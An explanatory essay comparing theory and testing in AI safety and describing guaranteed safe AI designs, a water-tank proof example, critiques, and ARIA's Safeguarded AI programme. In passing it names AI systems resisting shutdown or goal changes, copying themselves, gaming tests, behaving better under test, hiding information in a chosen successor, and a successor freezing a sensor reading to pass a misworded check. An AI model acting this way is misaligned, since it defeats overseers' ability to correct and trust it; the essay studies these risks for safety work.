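Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein make the case for theory, in a field now called agent foundations, in MIRI's research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They compare the problem to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a method that would play perfectly on a computer with unlimited speed, by examining every possible continuation. Engineers needed another 47 years to beat the world champion, but they knew what they were trying to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody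 could yet describe a system that would reliably pursue a useful goal in the real world, even on a computer with unlimited speed.

They wanted a theory of how a system should reason about a world it is part of, choose actions, handle mathematics it hasn't worked out yet, and decide when to trust a successor it can't predict. They also wanted designs for systems that accept correction. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

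On this view, designers must be able to read at least the mathematical definitions, because they have to judge whether the theory describes the system they want.

### The case for testing

Engineers have often managed without a theory. Steam engines had powered mines and factories for decades before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824, and people made boilers safer partly by studying the ones that burst. OpenAI took a similar view of AI in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Testing also keeps research closer to the systems people build than work on idealised agents does.

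Tests can produce numbers too. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times per million miles. But Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that such figures hold only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. A self-improving system also changes itself, so the test results of earlier versions are weaker evidence about each new one.

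Both sides can cite the history of bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for theory by saying that about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers learned some of that theory from the collapses, which they could do because a fallen bridge doesn't stop anyone from building a better one.

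The case for theory assumes that people might be unable to fix a failure, for example if a system copied itself to other computers or resisted changes to its goals. The case for testing assumes that dangerous tendencies will show up first in systems weak enough to correct, and that systems won't behave better in tests than afterwards. Agents have already gamed their tests, which counts against the second assumption, but people caught them and nothing irreversible happened.

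Suppose each generation of a self-improving system has a 1% chance of a serious mistake. If people can repair such mistakes, they will need to make about one repair every 100 generations. If they can't, the chance of getting through 100 generations without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Whether a 1% error rate is tolerable therefore depends on whether people can repair the mistakes.

Theory must also arrive in time to be useful. In 2024 MIRI announced that it no longer expected research of this kind to succeed soon enough, and moved most of its effort to policy. This shows that waiting for a complete theory would require people to stop building more capable systems in the meantime, but it doesn't show that testing is safe.

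### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of designs that need neither a theory of how an AI reasons nor trust in its test results. These designs have three parts:

- **A world model** describes the AI's surroundings mathematically, including what could happen as a result of anything the AI does.
- **A safety specification** states which of those outcomes are acceptable. It can rule out an outcome completely or limit its probability.
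- **A verifier** checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model, and issues a certificate. The certificate can be a formal proof or a proved upper limit on the probability of failure.

The AI may act only with a valid certificate. While it runs, a monitor compares the world model's predictions with what actually happens. If the two diverge, a simpler backup system takes over.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers, world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. A footnote adds that level 9 is sufficient for formal proofs, because "humans need not understand the system or proof". They need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. But Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able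 to understand world models, and give a low grade to machine-learned simulators that nobody can interpret. Most of the higher grades for specifications also require people to write or audit them.

Two software projects from late 2026 give an idea of how much machines can take over. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified the encryption code of the messaging service Signal, writing about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor's instructions. At a minute per line, one person could read them in about 11 working weeks,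 and could skip the processor description when checking the next program.

### A successor for a water tank

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and it proposes a successor that would use less electricity. The successor makes its decisions with a neural network that nobody understands. The specification requires the water to stay between 1 and 5 metres deep. According to the world model, the town's use lowers the water by 0 to 2 centimetres a minute, and the pump, when on, raises it by 3 centimetres a minute.

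The successor's program limits the network with a simple rule. At the start of each minute, the program turns the pump on if the water is below 1.1 metres and off if the water is above 4.9 metres. Otherwise, the network controls the pump.

The proof shows that if the depth is within the limits at the start of a minute, it is still within them at the end:

- Below 1.1 metres the pump is on, so the water rises by 1 to 3 centimetres.
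- Above 4.9 metres the pump is off, so the water falls by at most 2 centimetres.
- In between, the water can fall by 2 centimetres or rise by 3, so it ends the minute between 1.08 and 4.93 metres.

So if the tank starts within the limits, it stays there whatever the network does. A checker can confirm this, and would be just as reliable if the proof had three million cases instead of three. The overseer does not need to understand the proof or the network, but does have to read three other things.

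The specification's limits on depth don't require the water to be clean, and they would let the network wear out the pump by switching it every minute. They also don't cover later versions, so the successor could install a replacement without the protective rule. The specification should require every later version to pass the same check. It should also forbid changes to the checker, which avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

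The proof assumes that the water never falls by more than 2 centimetres a minute, but a burst pipe or a large fire could lower it faster. The proof also assumes that the depth sensor is accurate and that the pump responds to commands.

Someone has to confirm that the program running in the pumping station is the one the proof covers. A digital fingerprint can establish this, but an engineer has to visit the station to make sure that nothing else can switch on the pump.

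*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly says that a proof depends on a property, a model, its assumptions and a match with the deployed system.

An overseer can also ask how far doubt about the world model weakens a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proved property will hold for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the tank's model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any minute, the property will hold for a day with probability at least 99.8%, but for a year this lower bound falls to 59%. Approving the successor for one day at a time would not by itself improve the yearly figure, but it would help if people used each renewal to check whether the assumptions still held.

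### Whether the world is too complicated

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that most of the AI threats people worry about are hard to model, unlike a water tank. One application Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is a machine that makes DNA only after a proof that the sequence is unlikely to cause harm. Dickson thinks predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds also calls the necessary biology "wildly past the state of the art" in *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

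Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on guaranteed safe AI, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being precise. The tank's model predicts only that the town's water use won't exceed a limit, not how much water the town will use. Similarly, one could show that a virus would not infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that might be acceptable.

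This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but the narrower check guarantees less. A virus that destroyed crops could pass it, and so could DNA that harms people only when someone inserts it into their cells by other means, a possibility Dickson mentions. Biologists would also have to know enough about proteins to be sure that the check never missed a dangerous one.

Even a real guarantee can need a monitor, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor tests that model. If the tank's level fell by 5 centimetres in a minute, the monitor could raise an alarm before the water ran low. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is therefore wrong to say that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor. The commenter also calls the idea that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible "risible".

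*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system has limits that more computing power can't remove, because some systems contain more information than the verifier's axioms can handle. But overseers don't need to certify every safe system. They can reject a successor that is too complicated to verify and ask for one that is easier. In the tank example, the rule around the neural network makes the proof short, however complicated the network is.

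### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even with a perfect world model, people would have to say which outcomes count as harmful. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when shown out of context. Such cases are hard to cover in a formal definition of misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable substitute for harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once a capable AI starts looking for ways to satisfy it.

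Ammann replies that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can define a region of safe states, as the limits on the tank do, or only require that a backup system could always restore safety. She adds that other approaches to AI safety also have to bridge the gap between what people intend and what they specify, often less openly.

She accepts that the proposal doesn't suit chatbots, and recommends it for systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids. She also says that it doesn't try to solve the problems of agent foundations. This is a large concession for self-improvement, because the systems most likely to design their own successors are general-purpose ones like Claude.

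Ammann proposes confining such a system and letting out only answers that come with a proof. To stop it hiding something harmful in an answer, she suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. But a self-improving AI usually has more than one possible successor. The tank's specification, for example, would accept any neural network inside the protective rule. If an AI can choose freely among 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable programs, its choice can carry 100 bits that the proof does not cover. Ammann suggests limiting the AI's choice in such cases, which would also limit how much it could improve the design.

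### Whether people could read the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write many of the world models, because people can't write one by hand for something as complicated as an economy. Such a model might be accurate but impossible to read, in which case nobody could tell what the proof assumes. Carter warns that AI scientists will have no intrinsic reason to stay within human concepts.

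Dalrymple and colleagues admit that there may be a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and readability, especially in models of human behaviour. Their suggestions include favouring models that a computer can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss, and allowing for a range of behaviour instead of predicting it exactly. Ammann adds that people should not fully automate the writing of world models. She wants specialised AI systems to help human experts, who could still audit the result.

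In the tank example, an AI could replace the range of 0 to 2 centimetres with a neural network that predicts the town's use minute by minute. If the predictions were good, the successor could work with smaller safety margins and perhaps save more electricity. But an engineer can compare a range with years of records in an afternoon, whereas nobody can read the network to check its predictions for an unusual day. An operator who insists on a readable model gives up some of that saving, and competitors may not insist on one.

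Dickson also doubts that people could connect a proof to a particular machine. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see which program is answering. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a specific system, and tamper-resistant hardware. These could work, but inspectors would have to examine the hardware, and Dickson doubts that leading AI companies would give them enough access.

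### What ARIA had built by 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author. He planned to show AI systems working in the physical world under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would persuade others to release powerful AI only with such safeguards.

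The plan changed as AI improved. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he dropped plans for a team to develop AI for the programme because he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models. The programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects in the physical world and chose cybersecurity as the main application. Ammann adds in her revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on such safeguards had become less likely.

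In mid-2026 ARIA was still building and testing the tools, and the programme was due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theorists' goal as a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. One applied team had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of the industry's supply chains. The team was working with companies to develop AI tools, but was still far from having an advanced AI run a supply chain under a certificate.

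Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with models of the physical world. The evidence from 2026 fits this, since AI agents could verify Signal's code while ARIA moved away from physical applications. But ARIA said this was because cybersecurity had become more urgent, so its decision doesn't show that the physical projects failed.

### When a machine writes the specification

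If AI also writes the specification, a valid proof may give people false confidence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI translates requirements from ordinary into formal language, the result usually has correct syntax but often has the wrong meaning. For example, an AI might require the tank's *sensor reading* to stay between 1 and 5 metres. A successor that froze the reading at 3 metres would meet this specification even with the tank empty, and the checker would rightly accept the proof.

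AI can also help people find such mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it look for situations where two possible specifications disagree. For example, it could describe an empty tank whose sensor is stuck at 3 metres and ask the overseer whether that is acceptable. People who can't read formal code could answer. Ammann's programme is funding such tools because, as she writes, large-scale verification concentrates trust in the specifications and assumptions. This help is most valuable when it comes from a system other than the one under review.

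People must also have time to review what they are asked to approve. Yu and Jia fear that mathematicians could end up rubber-stamping proofs they can't understand, and overseers could do the same with specifications. Suppose a self-improving system proposes a successor every hour, each with 500 lines of new specification. At a minute per line, an overseer would need more than eight hours to read each specification, and so would fall further behind with every proposal.

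One remedy is to fix the specification and accept only successors that meet it. The system could then produce designs and proofs at any speed, and people would have to read the specification only once. They would still have to monitor the assumptions, and to read a new specification whenever a request from the system went beyond the old one.
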